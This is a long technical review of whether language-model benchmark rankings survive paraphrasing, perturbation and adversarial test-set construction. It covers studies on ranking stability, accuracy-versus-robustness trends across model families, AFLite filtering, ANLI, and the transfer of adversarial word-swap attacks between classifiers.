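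The models' average scores also ranged widely, from 24% to 87%. Six models averaged 24%, and five of those had almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they always picked the same option. Of the 561 pairs of models, 168 match one of these six with one of the 28 better models, and paraphrasing was unlikely to reverse the order of those pairs. If tau were exactly 0.9 and all the reversals were among the 28 better models, tau for those models alone would be about 0.85.

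*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in vocabulary and grammar separately. A Llama model made two versions of each test, replacing words with synonyms in one and rearranging sentences in the other, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The researchers ran 23 models on MMLU, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and on AMEGA, a benchmark of 135 open-ended clinical questions whose answers another language model grades.

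| Benchmark | Change | Average drop | Tau | Reversed pairs, out of 253 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 2 or 3 |
| MMLU | Grammar | 1.6 points | 0.99 | 1 |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 points | 0.93 | About 9 |
| SQuAD | Grammar | 2.7 points | 0.87 | About 16 |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.89 | About 14 |
| AMEGA | Grammar | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.87 | About 16 |

The numbers of reversed pairs are calculated from tau, ignoring ties. The SQuAD drops are in F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

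Replacing words in MMLU with synonyms caused the largest drop in scores but almost no change in the ranking, because most models lost similar amounts. Of the 23 models, 19 lost between 7.0 and 10.2 points. Some of this drop may not reflect a lack of robustness. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". Edits like this make a question harder for every model, so the lower scores are weak evidence of which model is more robust.

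Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle. This seems too strong for a tau of 0.87, which means that about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. They counted rankings as moderately equivalent only if they could show that tau was above 0.8. The grammar changes on SQuAD and AMEGA failed this test because the confidence intervals reached down to 0.75, but tau could still be above 0.8.

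*Brittlebench* (Romanou et al.) seems to contradict both results. A single perturbation changed the ranking of its six open-weight models (those with public parameters) in 63% of cases.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

*Brittlebench* apparently counts any change in the order. By that standard, the MMLU ranking with a tau of 0.99 changed too. A ranking of six models has five pairs of neighbours. If each pair kept its order 82% of the time, independently of the others, the whole ranking would stay the same only 37% of the time, because 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37. The order can therefore change in 63% of cases even if most pairs are fairly stable.

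Romanou and colleagues also report Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on how many places each model moves. If d is the number of places, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking of six gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91 across tasks, equivalent to one or two such swaps. Padding questions with quotation marks or newlines gave 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as if the top model fell to fourth place. These results are for prompts without solved examples. Rankings were generally steadier with a few examples in the prompt, though padding still gave only 0.73.

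So whether a perturbation changes the ranking depends on its type, not only on how much it lowers accuracy. Typos lowered accuracy a lot for every model in the opening table, while quotation marks lowered it far more for some than for others. The paraphrases in *Brittlebench* had correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, below the figure for spaces around punctuation. That looks less stable than the results of Lunardi and colleagues, but *Brittlebench* compares six models one perturbation at a time, while Lunardi and colleagues compare 34 using a median.

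The closeness of the models' scores matters at least as much. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, the 20 best models on MMLU scored between 57.2% and 86.1%. On SQuAD, the 20 best scored between 91.0 and 96.8 for how similar their answers were in meaning to the correct ones, and their ranks seem to be based on this score. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after the synonym changes, but the four models that overtook it had started no more than 0.4 points behind. Its fall is therefore hardly evidence that the original benchmark had ranked it too high.

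Small tests add sampling error, which can reorder close models even if a perturbation affects all of them equally. Suppose rewording turns 5% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, at random. Its true accuracy has not changed, but its measured accuracy will shift with a standard deviation of

√(0.10 / number of questions)

This is 1 point on the 1,000 SQuAD questions and 0.25 points on the 15,858 MMLU questions that Kostić and colleagues used. If two models' scores vary independently by this much, a 1-point lead will reverse about 24% of the time on SQuAD and about 0.2% of the time on MMLU. The SQuAD ranking could therefore be less stable than the MMLU ranking just because the test was shorter.

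These differences help reconcile the three studies. A ranking is fairly reliable when the models are far apart, the test is long, and the edit lowers all their scores about equally. It is unreliable for models a point or less apart, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between. Both paraphrasing studies also ranked the model that had written their rewordings, which could have given it an advantage.

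Even so, different datasets can disagree about which model is better. OLMo2 32B was 21 points behind OPT 30B on SciTail but 18 points ahead on PAWS, a reversal too large to be explained by sampling error. A high tau between two wordings of MMLU is evidence that the MMLU ranking doesn't depend much on wording, but not that HANS or a set of customer emails would give the same ranking.

### Test items that resemble one another

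The mix of questions in a single dataset can also decide the ranking. Suppose model A answers 90% of arithmetic questions and 60% of other questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 80%. If 60% of the test is arithmetic, A scores higher, 78% to 74%. If 40% is arithmetic, B scores higher, 76% to 72%.

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for such groups of related questions in four benchmarks, using between 8 and 14 models on each. For every question, they recorded which models got it right. They then shuffled each model's results among the questions, which keeps its average accuracy but removes any connection between questions. Questions were more similar in the real results than in the shuffled ones, meaning that models that got one question wrong tended to get certain others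 wrong too.

The researchers next grouped questions with similar results and changed how much each question counted, for example by keeping only the most typical question from each group. This moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking.

They also tried 100,000 sets of random weights. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half of them, while on CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarising news articles, reversals between any two models were extremely rare. Random weights of this kind are a standard way to estimate sampling error, called the Bayesian bootstrap, and they would reorder two nearly tied models even if every question were unrelated to the others. The weights based on groups are therefore better evidence that related questions affect the ranking.

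Related questions also make a test less informative than its length suggests. If n questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same group, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. For 1,200 questions in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, that is about 324, and the margin of error nearly doubles. Paraphrases are an extreme case. Lunardi and colleagues had over 264,000 of them, but these came from only about 53,000 questions, and a model that doesn't know an answer will usually get several versions of the question wrong.

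Related questions can be hard to spot by reading them. On ANLI, Ailem and colleagues found no link between how similar two questions were in meaning and how similarly models performed on them. They did find a link when they compared the explanations people had written for why a model failed, such as that it might be unable to do the maths. Two questions on different subjects can both require addition, which only becomes clear once several models have been tested on them.

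## Whether robustness depends on the model family

The reversal between OPT and OLMo2 on SciTail and PAWS looks like a difference between model families. Some larger studies have concluded instead that a model's ordinary accuracy determines how well it performs on unfamiliar or altered text, regardless of family. If they are right, someone choosing a model could compare ordinary accuracies and skip most robustness tests.

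The argument needs four premises:

1. Accuracy on familiar text closely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar or altered text.
2. Models from different families follow the same trend, so no family does consistently better or worse than its accuracy predicts.
3. The trend holds for the datasets and the kinds of change that the user cares about.
4. The models in the study are typical, and the researchers did not leave out the ones that would break the trend.

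In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) found that models' scores on SQuAD can predict their scores on new test sets very closely. They built the new sets by repeating SQuAD's procedure on new passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews, then tested over 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. A straight line relating the original scores to the new ones had an R² of 0.99 for Wikipedia, 0.97 for the New York Times, 0.90 for Reddit and 0.89 for Amazon.

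An R² of 0.89 still allows for differences between families. If the models' Amazon scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, their standard deviation around the line would be 10 × √(1 − 0.89) ≈ 3.3 points, so two models with the same SQuAD score could easily be 5 points apart on Amazon. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves, and their score dropped 3.0 points on the Amazon reviews, compared with an average drop of 17.4 for the models. The trend therefore describes the models on that leaderboard and need not hold for other ways of answering the questions.

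### Over 350 question-answering models

Awadalla and colleagues tested whether model families share a trend. Their models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters and included BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT. They used SQuAD as the in-distribution test. For the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, they used 15 other question-answering datasets, with text ranging from medical articles to film plots.

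Encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models followed the same trend after fine-tuning on SQuAD when they were given the same span-prediction head, an extra layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends. Comparisons of model size stayed within the BERT family or within the GPT-2 family, which held the architecture and pretraining data fixed. In these comparisons, effective robustness, the out-of-distribution score beyond what the SQuAD score predicts, had no strong correlation with the number of parameters. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference either.

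Awadalla and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture result is confounded because the models were pretrained on different text. If encoder-decoder models were inherently 3 points less robust, but the ones in the study had better pretraining data that added 3 points, they would have looked as robust as the others. The study shows only that these particular combinations of architecture and pretraining data performed alike. That is enough for someone choosing between the same ready-made models, but it does not rule out an effect of architecture.

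Averaging over datasets can also hide differences between families. For example, OPT 30B and OLMo2 32B look almost equally accurate when averaged over SciTail and PAWS, at about 62% and 60%. Awadalla and colleagues looked at individual datasets and found that most resembled the average. SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, was an exception. A higher SQuAD score brought a smaller gain there than on other datasets, and prompted models other than GPT-J and the largest OPT model lost the advantage they had elsewhere.

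How the researchers adapted a model to the task mattered more than its architecture:

- Prompted models, with or without solved examples in the prompt, had higher OOD scores than fully fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score.
- Models fine-tuned to write out the answer, without a span-prediction head, kept some of this advantage.
- When GPT models trained on 1,024 examples instead of 16, their SQuAD scores rose and their effective robustness fell.

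Prompting gave higher effective robustness but not better answers on unfamiliar text. The best model with examples in its prompt had about the same out-of-distribution score as the best fine-tuned model, but scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD. Some of its effective robustness may also come from using SQuAD as the only reference.

### Consistency on tasks that models have mastered

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that once a prompted model has mastered a task, it answers consistently however the question is presented. They tested nine open-weight models from six families on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDB to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

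Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined different instructions, two or four solved examples, added noise such as a random string, and two levels of randomness in the model's output. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On IMDB, where every model's accuracy was between 95% and 97%, the share of consistent answers ranged from 81% to 94%.

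A model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer, so the researchers compared their results with a random baseline. The baseline assumes that a model with accuracy a has probability a of answering any question correctly in any configuration, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance of 24 right answers in a row is therefore a²⁴.

High accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is very close to 100%. A model that is wrong 5% of the time averages 1.2 errors per question over 24 configurations, so it could get every question wrong at least once. The lowest possible share of consistent answers is therefore 1 − 24(1 − a), where a is the accuracy, or zero if that is negative.

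| Accuracy | Lowest possible consistency | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 95% | 0% | 29% |
| 97% | 28% | 48% |
| 99% | 76% | 79% |

The IMDB results are far above both columns, so high accuracy alone does not explain them. But the random baseline is easy to beat, because it treats all questions as equally hard. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and has a 20% chance on each of the rest would have an accuracy of 92%, and about 90% of its answers would be consistent, while the baseline predicts 14%. Beating the baseline mainly shows that a model gets the same hard questions wrong each time, as one would expect of almost any model.

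The 92.4% correlation is also weak evidence about whether families differ in robustness. The nine models scored 95% to 97% on IMDB and 34% to 68% on GPQA. In the published scores, about 87% of the variation in accuracy across all 54 combinations of model and dataset lies between datasets. The correlation therefore mostly shows that models answer easy datasets more consistently than hard ones. A model that is unstable on GPQA may be stable on film reviews. To find out whether families differ, we need to compare models that are about equally accurate on the same dataset.

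Some of those comparisons show large differences. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The fitted line predicts a difference of about one point, and the small sample of 100 questions can't explain a gap of 22. The two models belong to the same family, so something other than accuracy or family affected robustness in this case.

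The researchers also analysed published results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored 43%, with robustness scores of 56% and 57%. This fits the claim that robustness depends on accuracy rather than model family. But on its questions about Wikipedia tables, Qwen2 72B scored 86% with a robustness of 75%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85% with a robustness of 61%.

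Llama 3.1 8B was the most robust of the 14 models on the financial questions, at 63%, but it got only 4% of them right. A model that fails every time is stable, like the always-positive classifier. In their own experiments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked for this by separating consistent successes from consistent failures, and found much the same pattern in the successes alone.

They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as models master more tasks. The gap between the two gpt-oss models is a good reason to keep measuring it. Their experiments also left out adversarial attacks and closed models, so the results don't justify skipping robustness tests for either.

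### Trade-offs that model selection can hide

A model that relies on a shortcut can be more accurate on familiar text but less accurate elsewhere. For example, it might answer 95% of familiar questions correctly but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, while a model that reasons soundly would answer 85% of both correctly.

| How often the model uses the shortcut | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
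|---|---|---|
| Never | 85% | 85% |
| On half the questions | 90% | 57.5% |
| Always | 95% | 30% |

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such a trade-off in Camelyon17, a collection of medical images. They took ten copies of an image network whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, and retrained the last layer of each copy for one to ten passes through the data, using ten more seeds. Within nearly every copy, changing the length of training moved in-distribution and OOD accuracy in opposite directions. The pattern was much clearer when they also used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features, because these models covered a wider range of accuracies.

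They argue that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because of which models those studies included. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes, with all ten copies on the same graph. These models had almost the same in-distribution accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy, and the trade-off was no longer visible. Many studies also keep only the version of each model that scores highest on familiar text. In the invented example, that would leave only models that always use the shortcut. Adding more architectures may not help, because different architectures often learn the same shortcuts when researchers train them the same way.

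Most of this evidence comes from images, but Teney and colleagues also found a trade-off on a dataset of research papers. When they re-examined an earlier study of language models, they found an inverse relation on three natural language inference benchmarks but a positive one on question answering. The positive trends that Miller and colleagues and Awadalla and colleagues reported also came from question answering, so they may not carry over to natural language inference.

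The criticism about model selection applies less to Awadalla and colleagues' study than to most. Because they included models at several stages between prompting and full fine-tuning, they found that robustness fell as GPT models trained on more examples, which a study of only fully fine-tuned models would have missed.

The effects of random seeds can also be mistaken for differences between model families. Teney and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT models trained with different seeds scored about the same on MNLI but very differently on HANS. If a study compares one trained BERT model with one trained T5 model on HANS, any difference in their scores may be due more to the seeds than to the families.

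### Similar accuracy, different weaknesses

Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary accuracy with performance on basic skills, using CheckList, a method of small targeted tests introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues. They fine-tuned their 19 models on QQP to recognise duplicate questions, then ran 53 tests of skills such as handling negation, synonyms and the order of events. Every model scored above 89% on QQP, but their overall CheckList scores varied widely, and the smallest OPT model scored only 51%.

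No model scored above 60% on seven of the tests, so every family shared some weaknesses. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but the gains levelled off, and on several tests accuracy fell by 10 points from one size to the next. Two 13B models based on the newer Llama 2 did no better than T5-11B.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy determines robustness. The models had similar QQP scores, above 89%, yet one failed about half of the basic tests. A very steep trend could still link ordinary accuracy to robustness, because a small gain in accuracy near the top can reflect a real improvement. But a buyer could not use it, since the differences in accuracy would be too small to measure reliably.

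Attack success can also differ a lot between pretrained models. *destroR* compared five models that classify the sentiment of Bangla text. BAE, which replaces words with ones a language model predicts, succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model pretrained on several Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT, a Bangla model. TextFooler and two attacks that rewrite whole sentences also succeeded least often against MuRIL.

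The researchers attribute MuRIL's lead to its broader vocabulary, but they did not test this explanation. They measured these rates only after adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, so MuRIL might have been more robust from the start or might have learned more from this training. Each model had only one training run, so part of MuRIL's lead could be chance, though the lead's consistency across four attacks makes that less likely.

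### Separating family from adaptation

Separating the effect of model family from the effect of fine-tuning requires varying one while holding the other fixed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* comes close to doing this for both. It compares two versions of each of ten models trained to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. One version was trained only on 600 examples of the target task, while the other was first trained on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over two attacks (TextFooler and A2T) and all three tasks.

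| Model | Parameters | Target task only | With the extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |

Among the three small models, the extra training stage raised attack success by 5 to 8 points, at least as much as the 5-point gap between the best and worst families without it. In the full study, the stage raised attack success in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Comparing a RoBERTa model with the extra stage to a BERT model without it would make BERT look more robust, although RoBERTa did better when both had the same training.

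Model family still seems to matter somewhat, because BERT was the easiest to attack at both sizes and with both kinds of training. Architecture is probably not the reason, since RoBERTa, which has a similar architecture but more pretraining data, was harder to attack than BERT in every comparison.

Size had no clear effect on attack success when models trained only on the target task, but the larger models lost less robustness from the extra stage. It is unclear whether this continues at larger sizes, because the study's models with over a billion parameters also used a different fine-tuning method, LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

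*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for natural language inference. It compares commercial models, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples, with encoder models trained on all 550,000. The harder out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets include all three rounds of ANLI, and the easier ones include MNLI and SciTail.

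| Model | SNLI training examples | SNLI | Difficult OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |

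Fine-tuning made Gemini 10 points more accurate on SNLI and 11 points less accurate on the difficult sets. Teney and colleagues describe this kind of inverse relation, but here it occurred within a single model, so family cannot explain it. On the easier sets, Gemini improved by 2 points and GPT-4o-mini got worse by 3, so the effect of fine-tuning depends on both the test and the model.

After fine-tuning, the commercial models were about as accurate as the encoders on SNLI but over 10 points more accurate on the difficult sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research. Architecture may not be the cause of the gap, however, as they point out that newer models also tend to be larger and to have had much more pretraining. The number of fine-tuning examples could also matter, because the encoders trained on 55 times as many SNLI examples,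 and Awadalla and colleagues found that more training examples made GPT models less robust.

The fairest comparison of families here, though an imperfect one, is between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning. Both were fine-tuned on the same number of examples and had almost the same SNLI accuracy, but Gemini averaged 6.3 points higher on the difficult sets. More than half of that lead came from one of the six datasets, a test of cause and effect on which Gemini scored 75.8% and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.2%. Without that dataset, the average lead would have been 3.6 points. The models may also have seen some of the test data during pretraining, which Stacey and colleagues could not check.

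### Comparisons from 2026

Research from 2026 mostly covers prompted models and small changes to the prompt, and some of it finds large differences in robustness between models with similar accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 73% on questions about vaccines and Mistral 7B scored 69%. After one kind of change to the prompt, Llama fell to 70% and Mistral to 53%. Mistral also changed its answer more often, on 15% to 38% of questions depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 11% for Llama.

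More accurate models can keep their lead under perturbation. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini kept the same accuracy ranking under mild and moderate perturbations. Their initial accuracies were far apart, from 98% down to 72%, so moderate differences in robustness would not have changed the ranking.

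Size is a worse guide to robustness than accuracy, at least among small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst prompts for ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. On SST-2, this gap did not shrink as models got larger (rank correlation +0.26, p = 0.47). With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so a moderate benefit from size remains possible.

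The effect of size may also differ between families. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model lost 25% of its accuracy under random changes to the prompt, and the 7B version lost 10%. Llama 3.2 1B lost 10% and Llama 3 8B lost 13%, though the loss for the 1B model was not statistically significant.

Differences in fine-tuning also complicate these comparisons. *LANTERN* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models withstood perturbations better than the base models they came from. A study that compares one family's base model with another family's instruction-tuned model could therefore mistake the effect of instruction tuning for a family difference. Fine-tuning does not always improve robustness, since fine-tuning on SNLI reduced accuracy on difficult inference sets.

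The way a model answers can also raise accuracy without making it robust. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 42% of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 90% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Typos still reduced its accuracy with reasoning to 70%. The study also tests GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with its built-in reasoning turned off and turned up. That comparison stays within one model family, but with 100 examples per dataset it can detect only fairly large differences.

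Model families may react similarly to some changes to the input and differently to others. Romanou and colleagues repeated part of *Brittlebench* on Gemma, Mistral and Phi models to see whether their results for Llama and Qwen carried over. Word-level edits such as typos lowered accuracy in all three families. Padding the prompt did the most harm to Mistral and Gemma. Adding context moderately hurt Mistral, hardly affected Phi and slightly helped Gemma. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) likewise found no uniform ranking of families after adjusting for how well each model did on unaltered text.

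Ordinary accuracy is therefore a good guide to how robust fine-tuned question-answering models are on text from a new source, at least when scores are averaged over many datasets. For prompted models given reworded or noisy questions, accuracy helps predict which tasks a model will answer consistently, but two equally accurate models can differ in consistency by 10 or 20 points. On difficult inference sets, the more accurate model can be the less robust one. Pretrained models also differ in robustness to word-swapping attacks, but none of these studies separates the effect of architecture from that of pretraining data.

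## Test sets built against particular models

A comparison between model families is fair only if the test set treats them alike. This may not be so if the people who built the test used a particular model to decide what went into it. Such a source model can enter a test set in three ways:

- **Filtering.** The builders take an existing test set and remove the examples that the source model finds easy. ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, is an image version of this.
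- **Perturbation.** They alter each example until the source model gets it wrong, as Wang and colleagues did for most of *Adversarial GLUE*.
- **Writing.** They ask people to write new examples that fool the source model. ANLI, the inference dataset on which even the best fine-tuned models did badly, came about this way.

In all three cases, the source model's mistakes determine which examples go into the test. Suppose that the source model and another model each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the builders keep only the 200 that the source got wrong. The source scores 0% on this test, while the other model, which is equally accurate on the full set, scores 80% if its mistakes are independent of the source's and 50% if it shares half of the source's mistakes.

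### Filtering with AFLite

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 different source models. They used AFLite, an existing algorithm for removing easy examples from a dataset, and adapted it so that the test examples never influence the filter. On MNLI it works like this:

1. Fine-tune the source model on 10% of the training data. Then use it to convert the remaining training examples and all the test examples into lists of numbers, the model's internal representations of the text.
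2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random sample of 50,000 training examples.
3. Have all 64 classifiers label every test example. Remove the example if at least 75% of them (48) get it right.
4. Remove easy training examples by the same rule, up to 10,000 at a time, judging each one only by classifiers that did not train on it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left. Stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 training examples, or when the training set has shrunk to a preset size.

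The remaining test examples make up the filtered set. With most source models, the first round alone removed more than half of the test set.

The 18 source models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA, BART and DeBERTa, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Phang and colleagues filtered MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They also fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the full training data and tested it on every filtered set, averaging the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

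Stronger source models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest source, a large DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. The two common-sense tests stayed easier, and most models scored far above chance on them even with the strongest sources. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the source got stronger, perhaps because a weak source leaves in exactly the examples that simple shortcuts get wrong.

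The ranking of the 18 models also depended on which model was used to filter the test set. Models usually fell several places on a set filtered with their own pretrained model, and none rose. The weakest could not fall any further. The copy used for filtering and the copy being tested had been fine-tuned separately, so much of their shared weakness probably came from pretraining or architecture. Someone who filters MNLI with RoBERTa and then uses the filtered set to compare RoBERTa with ELECTRA is therefore likely to underrate RoBERTa.

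Filtering also left a higher share of examples that people disagree about. Five crowd workers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI example, and the correct label was the one that at least three of them chose, so the lowest possible agreement with it is 60%. The workers' individual labels matched the correct one 88.5% of the time on the full MNLI test, but 73.2% of the time on the examples left after filtering with the strongest source. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or simply mislabelled.

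Disagreement over labels does not fully explain the low scores, though. A crowd worker picked at random would still score 73% on the examples where no model passed 45%. (The 73% is somewhat flattering, because each worker's own vote helped decide the correct label.)

### Unfairness or noise?

Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A stronger source model leaves a larger share of examples that are hard for every model. The models then score closer to chance, so a few lucky answers can change their order. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%.

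The narrow range is probably not the main problem. On the full MNLI test, 17 of the 18 models already scored within 11.5 points of one another, from 79.3% to 90.8%. The loss of test examples is likely to matter more. The margin of error for an accuracy a on n examples is proportional to

√(a(1 − a) / n)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, the margin of error grows by a factor of 1.6. If filtering also leaves only a quarter of the examples, the margin doubles on top of that, so it more than triples in total. Several of the strongest models were less than a percentage point apart on the full test, and nobody could reliably rank them on the filtered test.

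But if filtering only shuffled the ranking through noise, models from the lower half would tend to rise and those from the upper half to fall. Phang and colleagues found no model that rose on the set filtered with its own pretrained version. So noise may explain much of the disagreement between sources, but it poorly explains why models do worse on their own sets.

### Examples that people write to fool a model

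ANLI is a clearer case, because its source model did worse than guessing. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a platform for collecting such data, describes how the examples were written. Each writer received a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the source model would misclassify. The source model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds. In the second and third, it was a group of RoBERTa-Large models that had also trained on the examples from earlier rounds.

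Phang and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on ANLI. On the first round, about half of the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones did much better. On the second and third rounds, nearly all scored at chance except the largest DeBERTa models, while RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. A model has to be wrong in a consistent way to score that far below chance, so noise can't explain RoBERTa-Large's result. But this is only one model, and only two of the models in the study had been used to build ANLI.

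Test sets that people write to fool a model are also filtered, though less visibly. In the later rounds of ANLI, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a verified error. If a builder keeps only the successful attempts, the test contains the small share that happened to expose a weakness in RoBERTa-Large. That share is smaller when the model they are trying to fool is stronger.

Even so, ANLI was hard for models that were not used to build it. GPT-3, a large decoder-only model from 2020, scored barely above chance with a few solved examples in its prompt. Kiela and colleagues noted that results on ANLI did not differ dramatically between models, and thought that dependence on the source model was not necessarily a big problem yet. That fits most of what Phang and colleagues found, except for RoBERTa-Large.

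AdversarialQA tests reading comprehension with three sets of SQuAD-format questions, each written to fool a different model: BiDAF (a network from before BERT), BERT-Large or RoBERTa-Large. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer shared too few words with the writer's. Models trained on SQuAD did worse on the sets written against stronger models, even when they were not the target, and being the target seemed to lower a model's score only slightly further. People were also less accurate on those sets, so some of the extra difficulty is in the questions themselves.

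A source model could also gain an advantage, as the two models that screen questions for *DecisionRobust* may do. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, checked for this by comparing the five model families that had helped filter its questions with three models from other families. Only two of the five families scored clearly above those three models, and the paper attributes this to the two families' strong safety training.

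This check could easily miss a bias, because a family that gained a little from the filter could still score below the outsiders if it was less safe to begin with. Phang and colleagues used a better design, which compares a model's rank on the filtered test with its rank on the full one.

### Adversarial transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it was made against one model and also fools another. The transfer rate from a source s to a target t is

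transfer rate = examples made against s that t gets wrong / all examples made against s

When Jin and colleagues gave WordCNN the film reviews that had fooled BERT, it classified 84.1% of them correctly, so the transfer rate was 15.9%.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured the transfer rate between every pair of 63 classifiers. Most were older networks: LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs (which also read the text backwards) and CNNs (which look for short patterns of words or letters). The rest included BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The researchers attacked 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, AG News and a set of film reviews, using PWWS (the synonym attack based on WordNet) and a genetic algorithm. They then randomly picked 500 of the successful attacks on each source model and tested them on the other models.

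To find out what affects transfer, they first measured the transfer rate between two copies of the same network with different random starting points. They then measured how far that rate fell when the source differed from the target in a single property. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

| What differed | AG News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Film reviews, genetic |
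|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation (how the model splits text into units) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word at the start) | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in all four columns. A network that takes whole words as input treats a synonym as an entirely different unit, while one that takes letters may still recognise part of the word, so it makes sense that they fail on different edits. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack. With the genetic algorithm, every property made a difference of less than 5 points.

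The result is also hard to apply to newer models. The study compared older networks that processed text as words, letters or a mixture of the two. Nearly all current language models split text into pieces of words, so they differ from one another much less in this respect than those networks did.

The next table shows the transfer rates between types of network on AG News with PWWS. The last row and column combine BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

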